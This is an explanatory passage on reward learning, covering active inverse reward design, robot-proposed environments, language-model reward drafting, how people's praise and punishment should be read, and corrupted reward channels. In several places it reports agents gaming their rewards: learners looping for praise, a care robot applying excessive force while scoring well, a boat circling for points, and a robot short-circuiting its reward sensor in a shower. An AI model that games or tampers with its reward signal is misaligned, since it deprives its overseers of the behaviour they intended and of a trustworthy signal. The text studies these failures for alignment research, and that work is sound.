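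| Flight | Stop | Overnight | Price plus what Alice would pay to avoid the drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | yes | yes | $14 |
| $7 | no | yes | $10 |
| $8 | yes | no | $13 |

Suppose the assistant already knows that she would pay $5 to avoid a stop. It can then infer from her proxy only that she would pay less than $6 to avoid a night flight, since otherwise she would have wanted the $8 flight. The proxy fits someone who doesn't mind night flights as well as it fits her, though she would really pay $3 to avoid one.

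Mindermann and colleagues propose asking Alice to choose between two deliberately poor reward functions. Neither penalises stops. One penalises only price and leads to the $6 flight, while the other also heavily penalises night flights and leads to the $8 flight. Alice would not write either herself, but she prefers the second, because $13 is better than $14. Both flights have a stop, so her dislike of stops does not affect the choice, which shows that avoiding a night flight is worth more than $2 to her. Together with her proxy, this puts the value between $2 and $6.

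The question works because it excludes her favourite option. If she could have written any reward function, she would again have chosen one that led to the $7 flight. With this method, *active inverse reward design*, the robot also doesn't have to guess which other proxies she could have written, because it wrote the list itself. The sum in the likelihood has only as many terms as the list.

### Expected information gain

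To choose among possible questions, the robot estimates how much each answer would tell it about the true reward. It measures uncertainty by *entropy*:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90:10 gamble has 0.47 bits, and a certainty has none. The *expected information gain* of a question is

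gain = H[answer] − E( H[answer | true reward] )

H[answer] is the robot's uncertainty about what the designer will say. The subtracted term is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew her true reward, averaged over the candidate rewards. It comes from noise in her choice, so the robot can't learn anything from it.

Suppose β = 1, rewards are in dollars, and the robot thinks it equally likely that Alice would pay nothing or $3 to avoid a night flight. The table compares three questions, each a pair of reward functions that lead to the flights shown.

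| Flights compared | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the reward were known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 or $8 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| $6 or $7 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two flights that are the same to her | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The robot can already predict that the designer will prefer the $7 flight to the $6 one, so asking would be pointless. It cannot predict her choice between two equivalent flights, because she would choose at random. A robot that picked questions only by how uncertain it was about the answer would ask her about those two. Mindermann and colleagues note that this criterion is common in machine learning, and they avoid such questions by subtracting the uncertainty that comes from random choice.

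If Alice picks the $8 flight, the probability that she minds night flights rises from 50% to 86%. If Alice were more reliable (β = 3), the same question would have an expected information gain of 0.85 bits.

### Small sets of reward functions

The simplest kind of question is a *discrete query*, a short list of reward functions from which the designer picks the best. She can watch the behaviour each one produces, so she doesn't have to judge the weights.

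A robot can learn far more from repeated short questions than from one choice from a long list. When a perfectly rational designer picks the best of ten reward functions, her answer is one of only ten possibilities. If the robot asks her to compare pairs instead, it can eventually learn her whole ranking, which is one of more than 3.6 million possible rankings of ten items.

Finding the best question by brute force is too slow, because a pool of 100 reward functions yields about 75 million possible lists of five. Mindermann and colleagues instead build the list greedily, starting with a random reward function and repeatedly adding whichever one raises the expected gain most until the list is full. This takes about 400 calculations for a list of five. The robot does all its planning beforehand, so the designer doesn't have to wait for it.

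Choosing from a short list of reward functions can still be hard. If one sends the robot through mud and another makes it bump into furniture, the designer may not know which is worse.

### Tuning a few weights

A *feature query* narrows the comparison. The robot fixes most of the weights and asks the designer to set the remaining few, perhaps by moving sliders and watching how the behaviour changes.

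The fixed weights determine what the robot can learn. Suppose it asks Alice to set the penalty for night flights, with the price counted at face value and the penalty for stops fixed at zero. The assistant then picks the $6 flight if the night penalty is below 2 and the $8 flight if it is above 2. Alice prefers the $8 flight of these two, so she might set the penalty to 3 or to 10. From either answer, the robot learns that avoiding a night flight is worth more than $2 to her. If the robot had instead fixed the penalty for a stop at its true value of 5, any night penalty below 6 would have produced the $7 flight, which she wants most. The robot would have learned only what it already knew from her first proxy.

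Mindermann and colleagues therefore optimise both parts of the question, choosing the free features greedily and the fixed weights by a random search followed by gradient descent. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights in whatever direction raises the expected gain. They calculate this gain as if each free weight could take only a few values: nine when one weight is free, five each when two are, and three each when three are. Even the slowest settings took a few seconds per question on one graphics processor.

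One could also ask the designer to compare trajectories instead of reward functions. Mindermann and colleagues argue that reward functions are easier to search, because there are usually far fewer weights than possible movements. They add that each reward function produces behaviour that is optimal for some goal, which should be easier to understand than a random trajectory, and that one set of sliders covers many reward functions. These arguments are reasonable, but Mindermann and colleagues did not compare the two approaches in an experiment.

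### Twenty questions to a simulated designer

"Active Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on two problems. In one, the agent picks one of 100 flights, each described by 20 features with random values. In the other, it moves around a 10 × 10 grid with walls and 20 objects, some "hot" and some "cold", and has to get close to the hot ones and stay away from the cold ones. The features there are the agent's distances to the objects. In most experiments, the agent considered a million candidate true rewards. It asked 20 questions about a single training environment and then planned with the average reward under its posterior in 100 new environments.

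One experiment compared short lists of reward functions with ordinary inverse reward design, in which the designer chooses from every available reward function. The full list did better at first because it quickly reveals the best behaviour in training. Repeating the question adds little, however, and after about five questions even randomly chosen short lists led to lower regret. Choosing the short lists for information gain improved the results substantially, and the greedy method did as well as a search through 10,000 random lists.

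With feature queries, optimising both the free and the fixed weights worked best, though choosing only the free features also worked well. These queries were effective even when the designer set one weight at a time.

The agent could also infer a true reward more complicated than any it asked about. In this test, the true reward depended on combinations of features. For example, a night flight might be especially bad if it also had a stop. The designer saw only linear reward functions, but the agent still learned about the combinations from her answers. When the agent wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it became confident and performed badly. More questions do not correct this mistake, because the true reward is not among the candidates the agent considers.

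All the designers were simulated. They chose their answers with the same formula and the same β (0.5) that the agent used to interpret them, so the agent's model of the designer was exactly right. Longer lists did better partly because the simulation assumed that people answer them as accurately as short ones. Mindermann and colleagues suspect that real people would be more accurate with short lists, but had no human subjects to test this on.

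### A feature the training environment lacks

If the training environment has no lava, the robot can't learn about lava even from good questions about that environment. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing new environments to address this.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* has the agent ask the designer the same question in several environments. In each environment, the designer sees what each reward function does and gives a separate answer. In simulations on a 12 × 12 grid, an agent that asked questions about a single environment came close to the best performance after about 50 answers, but it never fully identified the true reward. When the agent asked one question in ten environments, it identified the reward from the ten answers.

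In another test, every new batch of environments contained new features, and the agent needed about 40 answers. Asking for one overall answer per batch took less effort, but the agent then never settled on a reward. A reward function can be the best on the list in one environment and the worst in another, so an overall answer gives little information about either. These answers were also simulated, and the method relies on new features turning up in the environments the agent happens to meet.

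### When the robot proposes the environment

Assisted Robust Reward Design (He and Dragan) has the robot look for environments in which the current proxy may fail. An engineer typically writes a reward that makes a self-driving car behave well in a few traffic scenes, then revises it when she eventually finds a scene in which the car behaves badly. She may not find the worst scenes until the car is on the road, so the robot tries to show them to her earlier.

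He and Dragan describe this as a decision problem about the design process itself:

- The state is the set of environments the designer has worked on so far, together with her true reward, which the robot cannot see.
- An action adds one environment to the set.
- After each action, the robot observes the proxy that the designer writes.
- The goal is to end up with beliefs that lead to high true reward in the environments where the robot will eventually operate.

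The robot doesn't have access to those eventual environments, so He and Dragan replace the goal with information gain. For a possible new environment M,

gain(M) = H[w | evidence so far] − E( H[w | evidence so far, M, new proxy] )

where w stands for the true weights. This is the entropy of the robot's beliefs now, minus the entropy it expects after the designer responds. It is the same quantity that Mindermann and colleagues use, calculated from the other side. In the flight example, the robot starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about Alice's reward and expects to have 0.70 bits left after her answer, so the gain is again 0.30.

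After the designer writes a proxy for the new environment, the robot updates its beliefs with the usual observation model. It represents these beliefs as 500 sets of weights, scores each set by how well it explains the new proxy, and draws 500 new sets from them with probability proportional to their scores.

To save computation, the robot considers only 64 randomly chosen environments at a time and looks only one proposal ahead. When it predicts the designer's response, it assumes that she will write down her true reward exactly. It still has to plan 32,000 routes, one for each set of weights in each environment, and each proposal took about four minutes.

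### The merging car

He and Dragan tried the method on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost of three lanes. The environments differ in where two other cars and two traffic cones start. The reward has six features, including speed, control effort and closeness to other vehicles. There were 274,000 development environments, too many for the designer to check by hand. They then tested the robot in another set of environments, in which the other cars started closer to it.

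In tests with simulated designers, choosing the next environment by information gain led to lower regret than choosing at random or choosing the most crowded scenes, where cars and cones were nearest. Planning with the robot's posterior also worked better than following the designer's latest proxy. The useful scenes were not always crowded. In one case, the proxy caused a crash on a road with only two other cars.

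The comparison with the latest proxy depends on how careless the designer is. He and Dragan found that a simulated designer who worked on several environments soon wrote a nearly correct proxy without help. To keep her proxies imperfect, they made her less reliable as the number of environments grew. Her reliability parameter β was 0.1 divided by that number, while the robot assumed a β of 1. The method therefore tolerated a large error in the robot's assumption about her reliability, but a more careful designer would have needed the method less.

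He and Dragan then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards over four rounds with each of the three methods. Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so the two researchers counted how often a car driven by the designed rewards broke any of seven rules, such as those against collisions, speeding and leaving the road. Rewards designed using information gain led to the fewest violations on average in the test environments. The experts also watched how their own proxies behaved in each proposed environment, and their ratings indicated that information gain found more edge cases than picking crowded scenes did.

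He and Dragan object to searching for environments in which the car breaks a rule, because this misses failures for which nobody wrote a rule. In some of the proposed scenes that the experts rated as the clearest edge cases, the car broke none of the seven rules. In one, it narrowly missed another vehicle. Tailgating would pass every test too. Rules also have exceptions, since braking hard is uncomfortable but right if there has been an accident ahead. The ratings support this argument better than the violation counts do, because counting broken rules doesn't measure improvement in behaviour that breaks none.

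The robot can propose only environments that its simulator can produce, so it will never propose one with lava if the developers left lava out of the simulator. He and Dragan warn that the robot may still fail if it is used somewhere very different. If a proposed environment reminds the designer of something she forgot, she can add it as a new feature. The robot then measures that feature in all the earlier environments and reinterprets the old proxies.

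### What the two methods ask of the person

In active inverse reward design, the designer stays in one environment and either picks from a short list or sets a few weights. Each answer is quick, but she may have to choose among behaviours that are all bad, and the questions can seem odd to a designer who already has a working proxy.

Assisted Robust Reward Design requires more work from the designer each time, because she has to find a full set of weights that makes the robot behave well in an unfamiliar scene. But she can aim for behaviour she actually wants, and she sees a concrete failure she may not have imagined. If she writes a separate proxy for each scene, she also avoids the difficulties of designing one reward for all the scenes together.

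The robot can also learn more from a full proxy than from a choice between two options, which provides at most 1 bit. Neither experiment shows which approach would take the designer less time for the same result. The two could be combined, with the robot proposing a scene and then asking about a few weights in it.

### Questions aimed at what earlier teaching missed

Information gain depends on the robot's current beliefs, so a robot that is confident in a false belief will ask the wrong questions. If the flight assistant is 99% sure that Alice doesn't mind night flights, the expected gain from asking her to compare the $6 and $8 flights drops from 0.30 bits to 0.014, so the assistant will probably ask about something else.

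*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a method for choosing questions after a robot has learned from demonstrations. A person who shows a robot arm how to carry coffee may keep the mug upright and away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot may then wrongly infer that this distance doesn't matter. The method uses earlier work to detect from the demonstrations which features the person controlled poorly, and a language model to estimate which features are irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps its beliefs about the well-taught features, discards those about the poorly taught ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then chooses questions by information gain, which focuses them on the poorly taught features. The person answers each question by choosing between two trajectories.

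The robot can also tell the person which features it is unsure about and ask her to consider only those. It then ignores the other features when it interprets her answer.

In simulation, resetting the beliefs improved performance by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the usual approach of keeping all the beliefs inferred from the demonstrations. The explanations had mixed effects. When the demonstrations had missed only one feature, performance rose quickly and then fell as the robot kept asking about that feature, because the answers didn't indicate how to weigh it against the others.

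Merker and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people, which partly makes up for the reliance on simulated designers. Each person answered ten questions per task. Resetting the beliefs and giving explanations both significantly improved the reward that the robot learned, and each helped more when combined with the other. People found the questions easier with an explanation, but they did not significantly prefer having one, and some disliked having to judge a single feature when they wanted to weigh several. The robot in this study knew which feature the demonstrations had missed, so the results don't show how well the method works when the robot has to detect this itself. The participants also compared trajectories, not reward functions, so the study doesn't show how well people answer the questions in active inverse reward design.

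### Language models that draft the reward functions

In much recent work, a language model writes candidate reward functions as code. *Eureka*, a widely used method, gives the model a description of the task and asks for several candidates. It trains an agent on each one, keeps the candidate whose agent scores best, and gives the model training statistics so it can revise that candidate. In one round on a button-pressing task, the agents trained on eight candidates had success rates from 0% to 89%.

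*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) puts 14 reward-design methods, most of them of this type, into a common framework. The methods that use a task's benchmark score mostly rank their candidates by it to find a single best one, which reveals the designer's preferences only as far as the score reflects them. In active inverse reward design, Mindermann and colleagues instead choose reward functions that will reveal the designer's preferences, even if the resulting behaviour is poor, and the robot keeps a posterior over the intended reward.

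The benchmark score can be a poor guide to how well an agent does its task. Two of the researchers behind the comparison watched the trained agents and rated how fully they completed their tasks. Their ratings agreed fairly well with the benchmark on simple manipulation tasks (a correlation of 0.78), but the correlation was only 0.36 on tasks that involve physical care for a person and 0.26 on tasks for a humanoid robot. One simulated robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. All nine humanoid agents that reached at least three quarters of the reference reward moved in ways the raters found unnatural. Two raters are very few, but the excessive force on the patient's arm is clear without more ratings.

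Replacing the score with a model that watches videos brings other problems. Videos don't show contact force, and in the same study a vision-language model rated clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, a problem that only human inspection uncovered. Visual feedback can still catch things that a score misses. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot that should trot but learns to pull itself along with its front legs and drag the back ones. In the paper's system, a video model describes such faults, and a language model uses the descriptions to decide which earlier reward function to revise and how. People preferred the system's results to those of other methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, and the lower end of that range is hardly better than chance.

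*ICPL* (2024) is closer to a discrete query. A language model writes several reward functions, and a person compares videos of agents trained on them. The person's preferences determine the best and worst reward functions, which the model receives as examples for the next round. Like Alice, the person judges behaviours, but the method does not choose reward functions by how much the person's answer would reveal.

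Each comparison also takes a lot of compute. Mindermann and colleagues could prepare their whole pool in advance because planning on a small grid takes little compute. *RDA* (2026), in which a vision-language model revises rewards after watching the agent, requires a full round of reinforcement learning for every candidate, so a designer can't ask for hundreds of reward functions just to find the most informative pair.

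Language models can also help select and write the questions. *MAPLE* (2024) ranks possible comparisons by a numerical criterion, then has a language model screen the highest-ranked ones for whether the person could answer them. This addresses the worry about lists of behaviours that are bad in different ways. *APRICOT* (2024) keeps the information-gain criterion but has a language model write the questions, each meant to distinguish between two candidate preferences. To predict the answers, it has a language model play a user with each preference. The robot's estimate of how much it will learn from a question therefore depends on how closely that imitation matches the real user.

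## Rewards and punishments given by a person as evidence

A designer chooses a reward function before the agent runs. A person can also give rewards while the agent acts, for example by pressing a "good" or "bad" button or giving a dog a biscuit. The person doesn't need to understand features or weights, so people with no technical training could teach a robot this way. But the agent still has to work out what each reward indicates about what the person wants.

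In standard reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't need to infer the intended reward, because the reward it receives is by definition what it should maximise. Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), argues that this confuses the reward signal with the actual reward. On his account, the signal only provides information about the actual reward, and the agent should use it that way. Such an agent would gain nothing by taking control of the signal, because a reward it gave itself would carry no information about what the person wants.

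Russell's distinction leaves open what a person is reporting when she gives a reward. Even if the agent receives the signal intact and the person has seen everything that matters, the reward could mean several things.

### How praise for partial progress creates a loop

Many systems use a person's feedback directly as reward, without interpreting it. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) describes methods that add the feedback to a reward the agent already has, and others that use it as the only reward.

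*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a dog, Fido, to show how maximising a person's rewards can fail to produce the behaviour they want. Fido's owner wants him to walk along a path into the house, so she gives him a biscuit for each step towards the door. Suppose the path is three steps long and a step back earns nothing. If Fido goes straight in, he gets three biscuits and the lesson ends. If he alternates steps forward and back, he gets a biscuit every other step, so he has four after seven steps and can keep earning more for as long as his owner continues.

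Impatience does not necessarily save him. Suppose a biscuit one step later is worth only γ times as much to him as a biscuit now, where γ is a number below 1 called the *discount factor*. On the last tile before the door, going in is worth 1. Stepping back and forth forever is worth

γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

which is more than 1 whenever γ is above about 0.62.

Researchers call such a pattern a *positive reward cycle*. Fido's owner can break it by rewarding him only when he enters the house, or by making the punishment for stepping back large enough to cancel the biscuits. But then she has to check her feedback for loopholes, just as a designer has to check a proxy reward. According to Ho and colleagues, even people who understand reinforcement learning commonly create these cycles.

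### Reward, value, improvement or correctness

Suppose a dog stands at a fork. The short path is worth 10 to his owner in the long run, a longer path 6 and a shortcut through the flowerbeds 0, assuming he behaves well afterwards. Each step on either path gives her a reward of −1 because she has to wait. The dog takes the longer path. The table shows the feedback she would give under four accounts of what feedback means, depending on what the dog usually does at this fork.

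| What the feedback expresses | Usually takes the flowerbeds | Usually takes the longer path | Usually takes the short path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the step itself | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Long-run value of the action | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Improvement on current behaviour | +6 | 0 | −4 |
| Whether the action is correct | "wrong" | "wrong" | "wrong" |

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presents TAMER, a framework that corresponds to the second row. A TAMER agent learns to predict how much reward the person would give for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up rewards over future steps, so it avoids Fido's loop. On every tile, it predicts a reward of 1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back, so it walks straight into the house. An earlier paper, *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), reports that people trained an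 agent to clear an average of more than 50 lines of Tetris by its third game, about ten times faster than the best agents that learned on their own.

Knox and Stone describe their agent, TAMER, as modelling the person's reward. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) point out that an agent can sensibly consider only the next signal if that signal already reflects the action's later consequences. They therefore interpret feedback in TAMER as a sample of the action's long-run value, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. That value doesn't depend on how the agent usually behaves, so the same action in the same state should always get the same feedback.

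MacGlashan and colleagues asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, participants set a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (treats). They had learned beforehand whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and for two rounds the dog behaved accordingly. In the third round, every dog took the same route, which avoided the green tiles but was longer than necessary. On average, participants rewarded the first step of that round if their dog had been bad (9.8) and punished it if the dog had been alright (−18.3) or good (−10.8).

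MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that people judge an action against the agent's current behaviour, as in the third row. They model this with the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s and then behaving as usual, and V(s) is the long-run value of behaving as usual from s onward. Feedback of this kind gets weaker as the agent improves. If the dog at the fork takes the short path with probability p and otherwise crosses the flowerbeds, the short path's advantage is 10 − 10p, which falls from 5 when p is 0.5 to 1 when p is 0.9. The longer path earns praise while the dog still tramples flowers, but it earns punishment once he has learned the short path. A trainer can therefore reward a rough improvement and later correct it.

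The experiment supports the claim that feedback depends on past behaviour better than it supports this formula. A dog that did alright in the first two rounds behaved the same way in the third, so its advantage should have been about zero, but its trainers gave clearly negative feedback. They may have compared its behaviour with what they hoped it would have learned by then.

COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this model, changes the agent's policy directly and never estimates a reward. After each action it makes the update

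change in θ = α × f × ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

where θ is the list of numbers that determine the policy, f is the person's feedback and α sets the size of the change. The term ∇π(a | s) is the direction in which θ has to move to make the action more likely. Praise therefore makes an action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by π(a | s), the probability of the action, compensates for the fact that the agent rarely tries unlikely actions.

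If the feedback equals the advantage, COACH's average update points towards higher long-run reward, and MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that the policy converges to a local optimum. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) find, in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, that COACH can behave sub-optimally whether the person's feedback expresses reward, advantage or the correct policy. They prove that a modified version converges for all three kinds of feedback.

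People give feedback about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge, and this delay is a practical problem for any of these methods. The robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it had chosen between 6 and 24 more actions by the time the feedback arrived. TAMER spreads each signal over several recent actions. COACH applies it to the action a fixed number of steps earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before that.

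The last row of the table treats feedback as a message about what to do. Ho and colleagues formalise this with Bayes' rule:

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × … × P(f_t | s_t, a_t, π*)

Here π* is the behaviour the teacher has in mind, h is the history so far, and each factor after the prior is the probability that she would give that feedback for that action if she wanted π*. Suppose Fido thinks that she is equally likely to want him to go forward or back on a certain tile, and that she gives a biscuit for 90% of correct steps and 10% of wrong ones. One biscuit for a step forward makes him 90% sure that forward is right, and a second makes him 99% sure. He isn't trying to collect biscuits, so he has no reason to go back for a third.

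This is close to inverse reward design, except that the learner infers the intended behaviour instead of the intended reward. A learner who knows only which steps are right on this path has no basis for choosing steps on a new one when the owner moves house.

### Teaching virtual dogs and children

Ho and colleagues tested how people teach by using reward cycles, which are loops of actions that a learner can repeat to keep gaining reward. Teachers who expect the learner to maximise reward should avoid creating these cycles, or remove them once the learner exploits them. Teachers who use rewards as messages have no reason to do either.

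In all the experiments, the learner had to cross a grid of nine tiles from the bottom left corner to a goal at the top right. A path ran up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles were off limits. When the learner was a dog, the goal was a house and the forbidden tiles were flowerbeds. In one of the last experiments the learner was a child, the goal was a bathroom and the forbidden tiles were white carpet. In the first experiment, 39 people judged single steps by 24 different dogs, on a scale that ran from an electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to treats (+1). A dog can walk in a cycle by going up the path, down through the flowerbeds and back to the start. Four of the six steps in this cycle are correct and two are wrong, and the participants' total feedback for it was +1.20 on average.

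The participants also said which sequences of rewards and punishments they thought a dog would prefer to nothing. By their own answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one cycle that a dog would find worthwhile. Another 80 people did the same task with a scale of either only physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, or only verbal feedback. The results were almost the same, with 36 of 40 people creating cycles with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the verbal one.

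The participants used rewards and punishments in different ways. About 15 rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and eight did something else. The group of 16 seem to have used rewards to mean that a tile was allowed. A learner that took those rewards to mean "this is the right step" would sometimes learn to walk away from the house.

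People might still reduce their rewards as a learner improves, until the cycles no longer yield a net reward. Ho and colleagues tested this with dogs programmed to improve regardless of feedback. After two days of perfect performance, the dog walked the six-step cycle, and 37 participants gave it feedback totaling +0.67 on average. In a version with seven perfect days and 41 participants, the total was only +0.19, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Rewards for the correct steps along the path had also fallen, but still averaged about 0.43. The reduction therefore removed most of the net reward from this cycle, but only after a long run of perfect days, and other cycles may still have had a positive total.

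In the final experiments, the learners actually responded to feedback. In three groups of 180, each person taught a virtual dog or a virtual four-year-old for ten game days. Some learners interpreted feedback as a message about the correct behaviour, and others treated it as a reward to maximise. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but people were much more successful at getting the first kind to finish the task. The reward-maximising learners often stayed on the path to collect more praise.

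The reward-maximising learners could have been taught, since a simulated teacher trained every type of learner by giving a large reward for entering the house and punishing steps backwards or into the flowerbeds. Human teachers didn't switch to such a scheme, even though they expected a bonus for good results. In the first of these experiments, they gave larger rewards to the learners that planned ahead, which were also the best at exploiting rewards.

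Ho and colleagues conclude that people have a strong bias towards using rewards and punishments as communication. The evidence is very strong that ordinary feedback misleads a learner that maximises it. The evidence about what people intend is weaker, since someone who tried to set up incentives but did it badly would also leave cycles in place. All the experiments used the same small map and simulated learners, and Ho and colleagues accept that people may mix communication and incentives in other settings.

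People who are punished also seem to look for a message in the punishment. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to be as effective as a harmful one.

### Reward-rational choice

TAMER, COACH and the message model each have their own rule for learning from feedback. Jeon and colleagues propose a common form for these and many other kinds of evidence, which they call *reward-rational choice*. It has three parts:

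- a choice set C, which contains the options the person could have chosen;
- a *grounding function* ψ, which maps each option to a robot trajectory or a probability distribution over trajectories;
- a noisy preference for options that lead to better trajectories.

The probability that a person with true reward r picks option c is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β × E[r(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β × E[r(ψ(c′))])

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The robot then applies Bayes' rule. The grounding function is necessary because a reward function can score trajectories, but it can't score a button press or a list of weights.

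For a proxy reward, C contains the proxies the designer could have written, and ψ maps each one to the robot's behaviour in training. These choices of C and ψ give the observation model of inverse reward design. In the earlier example with a four-step dirt route, a two-step grass route and β = 1, the designer's choice of the proxy that led the robot to take the dirt route raised the probability that she dislikes grass from 75% to 96%.

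For reward and punishment, Jeon and colleagues use only two options, +1 and −1. Reward maps to the trajectory the robot took, and punishment maps to the trajectory the person expected:

P(+1 | r) = exp(β × r(taken)) / [exp(β × r(taken)) + exp(β × r(expected))]

Suppose the robot takes the grass route when the person expected the dirt route, and she punishes the robot. Punishing the grass route and choosing the dirt proxy both express a preference for the dirt route over the grass route, so they have the same likelihoods, 0.881 if she dislikes grass and 0.119 if she cares only about length. The robot again becomes 96% sure that she dislikes grass.

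Praise can also be evidence that the person dislikes something the robot did. Suppose she expects the robot to take four steps, all over grass, but it takes four steps with only two over grass, and she praises it. If she dislikes grass, the robot's route scores −8 and the expected route −12, so the probability of praise is 0.982. If she cares only about length, the routes score the same and the probability is 0.5. The praise therefore raises the probability that she dislikes grass from 75% to 85%. A robot that treated the praise as a reward for its route might instead conclude that crossing grass is good.

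A single reward or punishment compares only two trajectories, while the choice of a proxy compares the behaviour it leads to with that of every other proxy the designer could have written. But a person can reward or punish a robot many times in an afternoon. Neither kind of evidence provides information about lava if none of the trajectories crosses it.

With a proxy, the robot can work out ψ by simulating its own behaviour, but to interpret a punishment it has to know what the person expected, which may not have been observed. The robot could use its own recent behaviour to estimate this. In one experiment by Ho and colleagues, people's daily ratings of a dog's ability closely followed its true ability, with an average correlation of 0.95.

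Because every source takes the same form, the robot can combine sources by multiplying their likelihoods, provided they are independent given the true reward. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot arm that has to move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. A proxy reward that worked in two training environments still left candidate rewards that led to bad trajectories in two new ones. After the robot also received one improved trajectory and one comparison between trajectories, every remaining candidate led to the best trajectory in all four environments. The researchers generated the feedback from a known true reward, not from a human participant.

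The robot can also choose what kind of feedback to ask for. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most useful when the robot had little information about the reward, and that comparisons became more useful later for settling the details.

### What the common form leaves out

When a robot does exactly what the person expected, the model of reward and punishment maps praise and punishment to the same trajectory, so it gives each a probability of one half, whatever her true reward is. This doesn't fit Ho and colleagues' experiments, in which participants kept praising dogs that had been perfect for a week. Taking "expected" to mean the behaviour the person wanted doesn't solve the problem. No trajectory is better than the one she wanted most, so praise would never be more likely than punishment, even for a perfect robot.

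The two-option choice set also leaves out silence and the strength of the feedback. A dog owner can do nothing, say "good dog" or hand over several treats, and the differences may matter. One could add these options to the choice set, but each would need a corresponding trajectory, and it isn't obvious which trajectory "good dog" should map to.

Praise also doesn't cause the behaviour it maps to. A designer who picks a proxy decides how a robot that takes it literally will behave in training, so it makes sense to model her as choosing between trajectories. A person who praises a robot is reacting to something it has already done, and she may choose her reaction for what the robot will learn from it. The 16 participants who rewarded every step onto the path could have been teaching the robot to stay on the path before teaching it the rest of the route. To interpret their feedback correctly,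 a learner would need a model of how they planned to teach as well as of the reward.

Jeon and colleagues don't claim that their formula fits every kind of feedback, and they warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand. They also note that the robot loses evidence when it interprets each signal separately. If a person could have praised the robot, corrected its arm or explained the problem in words, but switched it off instead, her choice suggests that the other responses would not have been enough. They propose treating the choice between kinds of feedback as another reward-rational choice, with its own β, so that the robot learns from the kind of response as well as its content.

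## Reward reports that are corrupted or based on partial observation

To learn what a person wants from her rewards and punishments, a robot has to assume that the signal reached it intact and that the person knew what the robot had done, and either assumption can fail. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a house robot that discovers it can short-circuit its reward sensor by standing in the shower, which makes the sensor show the maximum reward. Averaging over many visits would remove random noise but not this error, because the shower produces the same wrong reading every time.

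### Corrupt-reward decision processes

Everitt and colleagues add one part to a Markov decision process. Besides the states, actions, transitions and true reward function R*, there is a *corruption function* C, which turns the true reward of a state into the reward the agent observes there:

R̂(s) = C(s, R*(s))

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the shower, C gives 1 whatever the true reward is. In states where the sensor works, C leaves the true reward unchanged. The model covers badly written proxies as well as broken sensors. For the racing boat that circles for points, the observed reward is high on the loop, but the true reward there is zero.

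The agent knows neither R* nor C, only which combinations of them are possible. Everitt and colleagues judge the agent by its *worst-case regret*. For each possible combination, they compare the true reward the agent collects with what it would collect if it knew R* and C from the start. The worst-case regret is the largest shortfall.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the agent can't rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. Then for every policy π, starting state s₀ and length of time t,

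Reg(M, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ × max Reg(M, π′, s₀, t)

where M is the set of all the possible processes, Reg is the worst-case regret, and the maximum is over all policies π′. However clever a policy is, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy there is.

The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror world, where the true reward of each state s is 1 − R*(s) instead of R*(s). The mirror world's corruption function undoes this change and then applies the original corruption. The observed rewards are therefore the same in both worlds, so the agent behaves the same in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step.

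For example, suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, and has 100 steps to spend between them. Both readings could be right, or both could be inverted. If the robot spends 70 steps in the shower, it earns 70 if the readings are right and 30 if they are inverted. The best possible total is 100 in either case, so its worst-case regret is 70. Always staying in the shower raises the worst-case regret to 100, while an even split lowers it to 50, the minimum.

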